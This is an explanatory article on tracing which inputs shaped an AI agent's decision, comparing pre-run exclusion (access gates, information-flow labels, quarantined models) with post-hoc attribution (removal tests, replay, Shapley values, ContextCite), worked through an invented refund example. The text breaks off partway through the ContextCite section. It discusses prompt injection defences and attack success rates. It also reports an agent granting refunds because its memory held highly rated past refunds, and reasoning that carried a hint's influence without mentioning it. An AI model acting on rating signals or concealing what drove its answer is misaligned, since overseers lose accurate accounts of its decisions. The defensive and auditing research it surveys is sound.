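# Removing inputs before an AI agent runs versus attributing its decisions afterwards

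## What is traced, and the two ways to trace it

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes the task or gives up. Before each step, the software around the model assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives for its next output. The context usually combines the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, earlier tool results and notes from past sessions. The trajectory is the ordered record of one run: the inputs, the model's outputs, tool calls, tool results and the final decision. In retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler arrangement, the software fetches documents from a store and adds them to the context, and the model uses them to answer a question. Many agents do this as one step among several.

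People who must answer for an agent's decision want to know which of these inputs mattered. A developer wants to know what to fix, and a customer may want reasons. In the European Union, a legal right to an explanation of certain AI decisions has applied since August 2026. However, the record-keeping duties that could support such an explanation do not apply until December 2027, as Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

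There are two broad ways to determine whether an input influenced an agent's decision. Exclusion keeps the input out of the model's context during the live run, so it cannot influence the decision. Post-hoc attribution estimates each input's influence after the run.

### A refund with two possible causes

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that is asked about a delayed shipment and immediately issues a refund. Nothing in the run registers as an error, and the customer may well be pleased. The agent issued the refund because its memory held earlier refunds with high scores.

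Consider an invented variant. A delivery company runs a support agent that can grant refunds. A customer writes to ask about a parcel. The agent looks up the order and gets back a tracking record, R, which shows that the parcel is late. It also searches its memory and finds a note, N, which says that refunds earn high ratings. Both R and N are in the context when the agent decides, and it grants the refund. Suppose that someone could run this agent thousands of times with each possible mix of the two inputs and count how often it grants a refund:

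| Inputs in the context | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| Neither R nor N | 0.10 |
| R alone | 0.90 |
| N alone | 0.90 |
| R and N (the actual run) | 0.92 |

Either input is nearly enough by itself to produce the refund, and adding the other then changes almost nothing. This redundancy makes "did N cause the refund?" an awkward question, because R is still enough when N is removed, and vice versa.

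In practice nobody starts with this table. The company has one run, from the bottom row, and must reconstruct any other row it needs.

Tracing also requires deciding what counts as one input. Qian and colleagues divide a trajectory into components, each a single observation or action, and then look for the sentences that matter within the important components. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call and its result as one component, since together they make up one exchange with the outside world, so the lookup and the tracking record share one score. The choice affects what an auditor can report, because a score for the whole note N does not show which line had the effect.

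### When each method acts, and what it changes

| Method | When it acts | What it changes | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Before the decision | The context of the live run | N never reaches the model |
| Removal test | After the decision | The context of a second run | The model gets the recorded context without N |
| Replay | After the decision | One step of the recorded run, and whatever follows from it | The run restarts at the memory search, which now returns a different note |
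| Record-based attribution | After the decision | Nothing | An analyst measures how much attention the model paid to N |

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a removal test. It deletes chosen sentences from the context of a finished answer and computes how probable the same answer is without them. The simplest version of this test, leave-one-out, deletes one input at a time and keeps the rest.

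Replay suits longer runs, where changing an early step may change every later one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restarts a recorded run at a chosen step and lets the agent decide everything after it again. The analyst can force a different action at that step, swap the tool result, edit the history or substitute another model. The analyst can also change nothing and resample the step, drawing it again from the same model in the same context, to measure how much the outcome depended on that one draw.

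Any rerun introduces new randomness, so a different outcome may be unrelated to the analyst's change. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this with a placebo arm. It restores the state before a step, checks that every earlier observation is byte-for-byte identical, and inserts a replacement action. In the placebo arm, it reinserts the agent's original action at the same step and lets the run continue. It counts only the difference between the two arms as an effect.

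Some record-based attribution techniques use the model's internals, such as its attention weights, or gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the unaltered input. Others compare the wording of inputs and outputs, accept the model's own citations, or have a second model judge the transcript. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that labels assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. In the refund case, a judge model would find a late parcel and a note praising refunds, but the transcript would not show whether the agent needed both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp do accept estimates that take less computation, provided that someone has checked the estimator against cases in which the altered run was carried out.

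Qian and colleagues use a kind of removal test, though it is easy to mistake for reading the record because it starts from a finished trajectory and never lets the agent act again. They reveal the trajectory to the model one component at a time and measure how much each addition raises the probability of the final action. The model therefore scores the refund from contexts other than the one in which it made the decision.

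### One operation at two different times

Exclusion and a removal test delete the same text, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues do both. After scoring the sentences in a context, they keep only the most relevant ones and have the model answer again from this shorter context. Deleting text during scoring measures its effect on an existing answer, while deleting it during pruning limits what the new answer can draw on.

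The timing affects what the company can conclude. If it had excluded N from the start, the agent would have decided from R alone and granted a refund with probability 0.90. The company could then say that N played no part in the decision, provided that N's content had not reached the agent another way. But without a run that included N for comparison, it could not say whether N would have made a difference.

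In the run that actually happened, deleting N afterwards lowers the probability of a refund from 0.92 to 0.90. The 0.90 comes from the same row of the table as before, but here it supports the claim that, given R, the decision hardly depended on N. It does not support the claim that N played no part, because N was in the model's input and without R would have raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.90. As Mahale puts it, an effect is always a contrast against something that happened, so what an analyst can estimate depends on which run took place and how much of it the company recorded.

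### Four questions about an input

"Did the agent use N?" can mean at least four things. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and connect the steps of agent runs, distinguishes several easily confused relations that cover most of these meanings.

If the software records what it passes to the model, the log shows whether an input was available. R and N were both available. A passage that the software fetched but filtered out before the step was unavailable, even though it appears in the retrieval results.

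A log can't show whether an input made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Wang and colleagues also distinguish between inputs that determine whether a step happens at all and inputs that determine only how the agent carries it out. For example, N might lead the agent to grant a refund, while R sets the amount. Mahale shows that an effect of exactly zero does not prove that a step did nothing, so an analyst who reruns the case and finds no change should interpret the result carefully.

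One question is whether the content of the decision came from a given input. If the agent writes to the customer that the parcel is four days late, and that figure is in R, then this part of the message comes from R. N could determine the whole decision without any of its words appearing in the message. An agent may also copy a sentence from a document whose removal would change nothing, because another document contains the same sentence.

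Whether an input was allowed to count depends on the company's rules, so measuring the model can't settle it. Suppose the refund policy accepts late delivery as a ground and rules out customer ratings. Then R may count and N may not, whatever the probabilities are. The nearest relation in the survey is support, which holds when a reader who compares two texts would judge that one justifies the other. Support doesn't imply permission, since a customer's medical record might give an excellent reason to hurry a parcel and still be off limits to the agent.

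Confusing these questions leads to false reports. Wang and colleagues describe a tool result that was available and changed a decision but did not justify it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a fact in its context and states something false. A search for supporting passages may find nothing, since nothing in the context backs the statement, while a search for causes should find the misread fact. For the refund, an auditor could truthfully report, without contradiction, that N was in the context, that removing it changed almost nothing, and that the company's rules barred it.

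### Two ways to measure a change

Anyone who runs the model again has to choose what to compare. One option is to keep the recorded action fixed and ask how probable it is under the altered context. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. For a recorded action *a* made up of tokens a₁ to aₘ, in context C, the log-probability is the sum

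log p(a | C) = log p(a₁ | C) + log p(a₂ | C, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | C, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

and the influence of N is log p(a | C) minus the same quantity for C without N. Many researchers divide by the number of tokens, so that long actions do not look unlikely merely because they are long. If the refund is a single action that the agent takes without reasoning first, removing N lowers its log-probability by about 0.02 (in natural logarithms), and removing both R and N lowers it by about 2.2.

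The other option is to let the model act again and observe what it does. This is closer to what a customer or a court cares about, but a single new run is poor evidence. Runs end in a refund 90 per cent of the time with N removed and 92 per cent of the time with N present. An analyst counting refunds needs roughly 3,200 runs under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Shah therefore reports a spread of outcomes with confidence intervals. He also notes that models hosted by a provider can give varying outputs even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose its most probable token.

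The choice often depends on access, because the log-probability requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested substitutes that need only the generated text and score how similar the new output is to the original. Some gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, depending on the model and task.

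The two measures can also disagree for reasons unrelated to access. An agent that always takes its most probable action will grant the refund whether that action's probability is 0.92 or 0.60, so a large fall in probability can leave the action unchanged. When two actions are almost equally probable, a tiny fall can change which one the agent takes. The recorded action is also one exact string, and its probability may drop because the agent would now phrase the same refund differently.

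Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *NavBind*, found such a disagreement in navigation models, which turn camera images and written directions into movements. They placed each model at 3,252 forks in a route, held its position and history fixed, and swapped the directions for one branch with those for the other. One model, StreamVLN, generated the same moves under both sets of directions at 32 per cent of the forks, and another, FutureNav, did so at 25 per cent. By that count FutureNav responded more to its instructions, but the matching directions raised the log-probability of the correct moves by only 0.44 per token in FutureNav, compared with 0.84 in StreamVLN. Sun and colleagues suggest that FutureNav may be less confident in its moves to begin with, so smaller shifts can change them. The comparison is somewhat rough because FutureNav moves one step at a time and StreamVLN plans several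 moves at once, so the two had to be scored differently. Within StreamVLN the two measures agreed, as the probabilities shifted less where the moves stayed the same.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the two measures agreed closely in text-based agents. They took successful runs in a science simulation and a shopping task, deleted the agent's written reasoning after a chosen turn, and had the model generate each later action four times. The model usually repeated the original action when that action's log-probability had fallen only a little, and did so less often when it had fallen further. This is encouraging for using log-probability, which takes less compute than generating the actions again, but they removed the agent's own reasoning, and the results may differ for an outside input such as N.

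The log-probability can mislead most where reasoning is involved. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and collected 40 chains of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted growing portions of each chain into a prompt that contained no hint and had the model finish from there, 100 times at each point. The more of the old reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so the hint still had an effect through the reasoning after it was removed from the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports a similar pattern after splitting a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that runs through the reasoning.

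Suppose the refund agent read N and wrote to itself that a quick refund would settle the matter. An analyst who deletes N but keeps that sentence may find that the score of the recorded refund barely drops, and conclude that N had no influence. To detect influence that passed through the sentence, the analyst has to delete N and rerun the agent's reasoning from the point where N first appeared.

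## Keeping an input out of the live run

Software can keep an input from affecting an agent's decision at several points before the agent decides. It can refuse to fetch the input, hand it to a separate model, pick other passages to answer from, or have the model answer twice and keep only the answer written without the input. The later the software acts, the more of the system has already handled the input, and the harder it is to show that the input didn't affect the decision.

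### Checking access before retrieval

The earliest point at which to keep an input out is before any software fetches the document's text. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between the model and an organisation's document store. A search turns the request into a list of candidate documents, identified only by number. For each one, the gate compares the requester's role, and their relationship to the person the document concerns, with a label someone attached to the document in advance. The software then fetches the permitted documents and adds them to the context. The gate doesn't use the wording of the request, so clever phrasing can't widen access. In the refund case, the company could label notes about customer ratings as off limits for refund decisions. N would then stay in the store, and the agent would decide from R.

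The gate only compares fields, and it does this reliably. In a synthetic clinic with 105 documents and 24 requesters, it reproduced the written policy for all 2,520 combinations. The labels are less reliable. When Thornton and colleagues had six language models write them, the models gave the right sensitivity level to 78 to 86 per cent of the documents, but the right list of permitted roles to as few as 23 per cent. When a model labelled the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings. A company that lets a model label its notes therefore can't assume that N received the label that keeps it out.

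### Labels that follow the text

An agent often learns which documents it needs only as it works, so checking them in advance may be impossible or too coarse. Information-flow control, a technique from computer security, attaches a label to everything the agent reads and checks the labels before the agent acts. A label usually records whether the source is trusted and who may read the text.

When the model produces an output, the software can't tell which parts of the context shaped it, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. For three messages m₁, m₂ and m₃, this is written

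label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ label(m₃)

where ⊔ stands for the least restrictive label that respects all the others. The output counts as trusted only if every message is trusted, and only people who may read every message may read it. Suppose the refund agent has three messages in its context:

| Message | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | Trusted | Customer and staff |
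| Tracking record R | Trusted | Customer and staff |
| Note N, written from other customers' cases | Untrusted | Staff only |
| **Anything the agent now writes** | **Untrusted** | **Staff only** |

This is safe because it assumes that N shaped the output. If N did, the output already carries N's restrictions, and a rule that lets only trusted outputs trigger a payment will stop the refund.

However, the rule marks too much. Suppose the agent writes "your parcel is four days late". The fact comes from R, which the customer is allowed to read, but the software would still block the message because N was in the context. The blocked message then joins the context and passes its label on to whatever the agent writes next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end point label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and tracking them becomes useless. Someone tracing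 a decision can use a combined label to see which inputs could have influenced it, but not which ones did.

*GIF* (2026) proposes a finer measure, which slightly perturbs the numerical representation of each stretch of input and records how far the model's output probabilities shift. If they barely shift, the stretch carries little information into the output, so the software need not restrict the output because of it. This would reduce label explosion, but the label would then depend on an estimate of influence, and the response to a slight perturbation of N may differ from the response to removing it.

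### Keeping untrusted text away from the deciding model

Another remedy is to keep restricted text out of the deciding model's context even when the task requires it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES, a system that does this. When a tool returns text that would make the label on the context of the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, more restrictive, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name in a later tool call, and the software fills in the text when the call runs. If a user asks for three emails to be sent to a colleague, the planner can arrange this without reading them.

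For tasks that involve reading the text, such as summarising it, the planner can send the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into another variable. If the planner needs the answer in its own context, it has to open that variable, and the context then takes on the variable's label. The planner can require an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information.

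Costa and colleagues want to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A one-bit answer is too short to contain an instruction, but it can be enough to decide a refund. If the quarantined model reads N and answers yes to "do past cases favour a refund?", that answer could sway the planner as much as the note would have.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) separates planning from reading more strictly. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never sees a tool's result. A checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if untrusted data would reach an action that requires trusted data. A quarantined model's summary of an untrusted email is also labelled untrusted. Results saved for later requests keep their labels, and later planners see only a description of each result.

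*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to agents that run commands on a computer. The software records which files and network addresses each command opens, combines their labels, and stores the combined label with every file the command writes. If the refund agent writes a file after reading N, that file still carries N's restrictions when another session opens it a month later. FlowSh still lets the model read N, but it blocks the actions that N's label rules out or refers them to a person.

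All three designs lower the share of tasks that agents complete when nobody is attacking them:

| System and model | Tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | Linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
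| FlowSh, GPT-6.2 Sol | Knowledge work, nobody to approve exceptions | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| FlowSh, GPT-6.2 Sol | Knowledge work, with an approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |

The rows are not comparable across systems because their baselines differ. The unchecked figure for FIDES comes from an ordinary agent that reads everything. The one for SPA comes from SPA's own planner with label checking switched off, so comparing against it doesn't measure whatever the planner loses by never seeing tool results.

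Better models may reduce some of the loss in task completion. FIDES completed 41 per cent of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 per cent with OpenAI's o1, which was better at handling the variables. But much of the loss comes from tasks that depend on outside information. Without an approver, FlowSh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. An approver recovers most of the loss, although Kim and colleagues simulated an ideal one who refused every call influenced by an attack and allowed all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people approve about 93 per cent of permission requests from its coding agent.

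How much this improves security depends on how vulnerable the agent already was. When Kim and colleagues assumed that any attack the model read would take full control of it, every attack succeeded against an unrestricted agent and none against FlowSh. In SPA, attacks on single requests succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time even without label checks, so planning before reading had already stopped nearly all of them. Girrens and Wang caution that the attack they used is a weak test of malicious text that lies dormant in memory.

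### Selecting passages before answering

In a select-then-generate design, one step chooses which passages to use and the model then answers from those alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this design when they prune a context to its most relevant sentences. Agents also routinely trim old messages, but to save space rather than to exclude a particular input.

How much such a design guarantees depends on what the selector reads. If the company already knows that a refund decision must rest on trusted sources, it can restrict the search to documents with that label, and the selector doesn't need to read N. A selector that compares the passages with each other, or with a draft answer, has to read N. Kim and colleagues describe a system called RTBAS that predicts which inputs will influence the next output, sets the context's label from those inputs, and removes any inputs with labels more restrictive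 than the context's. The model that writes the output doesn't see the removed text, but the prediction may have depended on it.

### Answering again from a reduced context

Sometimes nobody knows beforehand which sources an answer will need. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this case. The model first answers from all the documents. The method then searches for a less restricted set of documents that would support nearly the same answer, and the model answers again from that set alone.

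The search uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model. For a one-token answer, it is 1 divided by the token's probability. Siddiqui and colleagues set a tolerance λ and accept a smaller context if the original answer's perplexity rises by no more than λ. They try only the subsets of documents that correspond to a less restrictive label, such as "all the trusted documents", which keeps the number of model calls low when there are few labels.

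Suppose that the refund is a single token, R is trusted and N is untrusted:

1. The model reads R and N and grants a refund. The probability of this was 0.92, so the perplexity is 1/0.92, or about 1.09.
2. The software computes the perplexity of the same refund given R alone, which is 1/0.90, or about 1.11. The rise of 0.02 is well within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used for their agent tests.
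3. The model decides again from R alone.
4. The software discards the first decision and returns the second, labelled trusted.

The second step is a removal test. Some systems use such tests to decide whether a tool call may go ahead, but here the test only guides the choice of context. If its estimate of N's influence is wrong, the second decision may be worse than the first, but N is still missing from the context that produced it. The second decision is also sampled anew, so even after granting a refund in step 1, the agent will refuse one in step 3 about one time in ten.

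This method depends on redundancy, which also makes it awkward to say what caused the first refund. The software can remove N because R is enough. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a trusted source can in effect endorse an untrusted one by repeating what it said, since the software can then drop the untrusted copy.

The test used Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, and 40 hand-written agent conversations. In 20 of these the untrusted document was unnecessary, and the software correctly dropped it in 17 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. After the removals, the answers were about as close in wording to the reference answers as before. When the answer needed the untrusted document, leaving it out lowered the similarity score by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversations were short and offered at most two retrieved documents each, so a long agent run would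 be a much harder test.

### What exclusion guarantees

The guarantee can be stated exactly. Write C(n) for the context the model receives when the note's content is n. Exclusion succeeds if C(n) is the same text whatever n happens to be. Since the model's probabilities depend only on its context and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, it follows that for every action *a* and any two possible notes n and n′,

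p(a | C(n)) = p(a | C(n′))

In words, if neither the input nor anything derived from it reached the model, it had no influence through the context.

The same reasoning applies to a run of many steps. If the first context doesn't depend on N, neither do the probabilities of the first action. As long as the tool called doesn't use N, the action's result doesn't depend on N either, so neither does the second context, and so on up to the decision. A payment tool that looks up past ratings before it returns a recommended amount would bring N back into the run.

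Computer scientists call this property non-interference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a version for agent programs. Because model outputs are partly random, this version compares the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs. It also ignores whether a run finishes.

The company therefore needs no reruns to support its claim that N did not influence the refund through the context, because this follows from how the context was built. The same claim holds for every run under the same rule, including runs in which the agent refused.

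Filtering out the note N prevents the company from learning what effect it would have had. The actual note would have made almost no difference, but a note warning that auditors were reviewing all refunds might have cut the probability of a refund from 0.90 to 0.05. The agent would behave identically in both cases because it would see neither note. To find out what the filter had changed, the company would have to show the note to a model in a test that didn't affect any customer's refund.

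### How the guarantee fails

Copies are the most common problem. An agent with long-term memory writes new memories from old ones, and it may have summarised N as "be generous with late parcels" before anyone decided to exclude N. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a run in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting the original message leaves these derived memories in place. One widely used memory program also saves the text of a deleted memory in its history table.

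*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting the stored record from a running agent changed nothing, because the information survived in the agent's earlier answer, summary, plan and cache. In one set of tool-using tasks, 98 per cent of the leaks passed through the arguments that control a tool call, where someone reading only the agent's messages would miss them.

The remedy is provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and what it passed through. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) stores memories as a graph that links each summary to its sources, so that deleting N also reaches whatever the agent derived from it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, a method that used provenance to rebuild only the affected parts left no detectable leak and recomputed 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full reset. But the record has to exist before the deletion, and *Forget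 the Lineage* observes that information moves between memories in ways the store doesn't detect, as when one summary picks up a detail from an older one.

An input can also reach the agent through the model's weights. If the company had trained its agent on past support conversations, including the highly rated refunds behind N, the lesson of N could be in the weights, and no filter on the context would remove it. Thornton and colleagues accept this limit and say that their gate governs "delivery, not utterance". Removing the lesson from the weights is a separate and harder task. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, the result of unlearning depends on the order of the training stages. Matching a model that never saw the data therefore requires the full training history, which most of these agents don't keep.

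Even when no copy survives anywhere, another field may stand in for the excluded one. This problem is familiar from attempts to prevent discrimination in lending and hiring. Removing race or sex from an application leaves details such as postcode or first name, which may be correlated with it. Suppose that the delivery company hides customers' ages from its agent, but the agent can see whether a customer phoned or used the app. Say that 80 per cent of customers over 70 phone, compared with 20 per cent of younger ones, and that the agent refunds 90 per cent of callers and 50 per cent of app users. The refund rates by age are then

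over 70: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

younger: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The guarantee still holds in this example, because editing the age field would change nothing. But older customers get refunds far more often. The company can truthfully say that the age field had no influence, but it would mislead people if it said its decisions had nothing to do with age.

In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, a user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines, which were untrusted, but left the amounts and dates visible. Without opening the subject lines, the model took a large amount as the sign of a suspicious transaction and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the agent had acted only on trusted data. The case shows that a model may decide from another field when one is hidden, but it is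 a single case and doesn't show how closely amounts track what the subject lines would have revealed.

Finally, removing an input can itself reveal something about it. Thornton and colleagues warn that if a system ranks documents by their content before it checks permissions, the order can carry information about documents the requester isn't allowed to see. If a search picks the five best matches and the gate then removes one, the model receives only four, and the gap shows that another relevant document exists. A message such as "one note about customer ratings withheld" would also reveal its subject.

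Answering again from a reduced context has the same weakness. N is absent from the second context, but the software chose that context after comparing it with an answer that N may have shaped. If N had led to a first answer that R couldn't support, the software would have kept N. With two possible contexts, the choice carries at most one bit of information. A selector that picks two passages out of ten has 45 possible choices, which can carry up to log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. The actual leak may be far smaller, but these limits show why Siddiqui and colleagues' guarantee covers the answer once the context is fixed, but not the choice of context.

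An agent's choice of actions can leak information in this way too. FIDES tracks the data that passes into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues decided that closing this gap would block too many useful actions. SPA closes it within a plan. If a step runs only when some condition on N is true, the step takes on N's label even if none of N's text reaches it. A filter on the context can meet the same standard if it uses only facts that don't depend on the note's contents, such as its author or the store it came from. In the refund case, the company could withhold every note from the ratings store, whether or not it mentions refunds, and give the model no sign of how many there were.

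## Removing retrieved text and running the model again

A company that let the note N into the live run can still delete it from the recorded context and compute how probable the same refund would have been. Leave-one-out does this for every source in turn. For a recorded answer *a* and a source sᵢ in the context C, the score is

LOO(sᵢ) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without sᵢ)

A source gets a positive score if deleting it made the answer less probable, and a negative score if deleting it made the answer more probable. Because the answer is already written, each run is a single pass through the model. With n sources, leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs, one for the full context and one for each deletion. The test suits answers that a model gives in one step, while agent runs with more steps require replay.

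### Necessary and sufficient sources

Leave-one-out tests whether a source is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, the analyst keeps that source and deletes all the others. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, defined both tests for a citation, meaning a set of sentences E that a model names as the basis for a statement:

necessity(E) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without E)

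sufficiency(E) = log p(a | E) − log p(a | C)

If sufficiency is close to zero, E alone supports the answer about as well as the full context does. In the refund case, N has a necessity of log 0.92 − log 0.90, or about 0.02, and a sufficiency of about −0.02. So N is almost sufficient but hardly necessary, as is the tracking record R.

Chuang and colleagues add the two scores to rate a citation. The full-context term cancels, leaving log p(a | E) − log p(a | C without E). For N this is log 0.90 − log 0.90, or zero, because the refund is equally probable with N alone or R alone. Citing R and N together scores log 0.92 − log 0.10, or about 2.2. The combined score therefore shows that the two inputs mattered only if someone proposes them as a pair.

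Sufficiency tests also have a weakness, because they can underrate passages that the model needs together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether Alice is taller than Charlie. In one passage, Alice is taller than Bob, and in another, Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage scores well when it is the only one left. Leave-one-out handles this case, because deleting either passage breaks the inference.

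The two tests can also give very different results for the same passages when they measure accuracy instead of probability. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with relevant passages, and used several attribution methods to rank the passages. Qwen3-32B gained as much accuracy from the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest as from the full context. Removing those three from the full context lost only 44 per cent of the gain, since the remaining passages could supply much of the same information.

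### What the refund numbers mean

Here are the possible deletions in the refund case, in plain probabilities:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out for N | 0.92 − 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Leave-one-out for R | 0.92 − 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Removing both | 0.92 − 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Shapley value of N | (0.80 + 0.02) / 2 | 0.41 |
| Shapley value of R | (0.80 + 0.02) / 2 | 0.41 |

Removing both inputs lowers the probability of a refund by 0.82, although their leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.04. Each score of 0.02 is correct, given that the other input was there. Their sum understates the combined effect because leave-one-out never removes both reasons for a refund at once.

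The figure of 0.82 is the effect of the pair, and it doesn't say how to divide that effect between R and N. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides it by imagining that the inputs arrive one at a time. If N arrives first, the probability of a refund rises from 0.10 to 0.90, a gain of 0.80. If N arrives after R, the gain is only 0.02. The average over the two orders is 0.41. With n sources, and v(S) standing for the probability of the answer given a set of sources S, the general formula is

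φ(sᵢ) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with sᵢ) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out sᵢ. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in S arrive before sᵢ.

Shapley values are attractive for sharing out credit because they always add up to the effect of removing everything, here 0.82. *MaxShapley*, a 2025 paper on fair attribution in search engines that write answers, uses the full Shapley calculation as the standard for judging every approximation that needs less computation. But no deletion the company could make would change the probability by 0.41, the Shapley value of N. Removing N lowers the probability by 0.02 if R is present and by 0.80 if it isn't. The 0.41 is the average of these two effects, and it depends on a choice to count both orders equally, even though the agent received the two inputs together.

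The Shapley value also depends on how the analyst divides up the context. Suppose the agent's memory had returned four notes like N, and that any one of them or R would have been enough. Each of the five would then have a Shapley value of about 0.82 / 5, or 0.16, and the four notes together would get 0.66. If the analyst instead treated the four notes as one source, that source would get 0.41, even though the agent and its decision would be the same.

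### How often sources repeat each other

Real documents often repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports, filings and slide decks in *One Fact, Many Places*. Earlier researchers had marked where each answer could be found. For about one question in five, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the marked places. For questions about financial reports, the share was about half, because these reports give the same figure in several statements.

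Yuan and colleagues then took questions that a model had answered correctly with a copy of the fact in view, and masked either the marked passage or every known statement of the fact. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly with only the marked passage masked, and 53 per cent with every known statement masked. Across four models, between 41 and 56 per cent of the answers stayed correct without the marked passage but not once all the known copies were masked. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A language model originally labelled the copies, and two people who checked a sample found that it had missed some.

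Masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. It doesn't show which copy the model used, as Yuan and colleagues point out. If two passages contain the same fact, the results of masking either or both don't depend on which one the model used.

Software can find many of these copies. When Yuan and colleagues masked the copies that a program had detected, they closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking one passage and masking every copy. This wouldn't help the delivery company, because R and N are alternative reasons for the same action, not copies of each other. An analyst would discover this only by deleting both together.

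### ContextCite

One way to catch such combinations without trying them all is to delete sources at random, many at a time, and work out from the results which ones mattered. This is the idea behind ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024 and which later researchers still use as a baseline. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into n sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random subset by tossing a fair coin for each source, and delete the sources that come up tails. Record the choice as a list v of ones and zeros, where vᵢ = 1 means that source i stayed.
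3. Compute f(v), the probability of the original answer given the sources that stayed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of runs, between 32 and 256 in the original tests.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the results from the lists, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The linear model is

log [ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The left-hand side is the logit of the probability because a logit, like a sum of weights, can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. ContextCite chooses the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero.

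A few runs are enough because a sentence in an answer usually depends on only a handful of sources. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of sources that matter and n is the total number of sources. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a model for 98 source sentences from 32 runs. The same runs can be used for every statement in the answer, so attributing a second sentence takes almost no extra computation.

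The refund case has only four subsets, so the fit is easy to do by hand. The logits are −2.20 with neither input, 2.20 with either one alone and 2.44 with both. Without the penalty, the best weight is 2.32 for both R and N. Unlike leave-one-out, ContextCite gives both inputs large scores, because half of the runs that test N leave out R.

However, the fitted model describes the agent badly:

| Inputs | Actual probability of a refund | Probability from the linear model |
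|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| One of them | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.97 |

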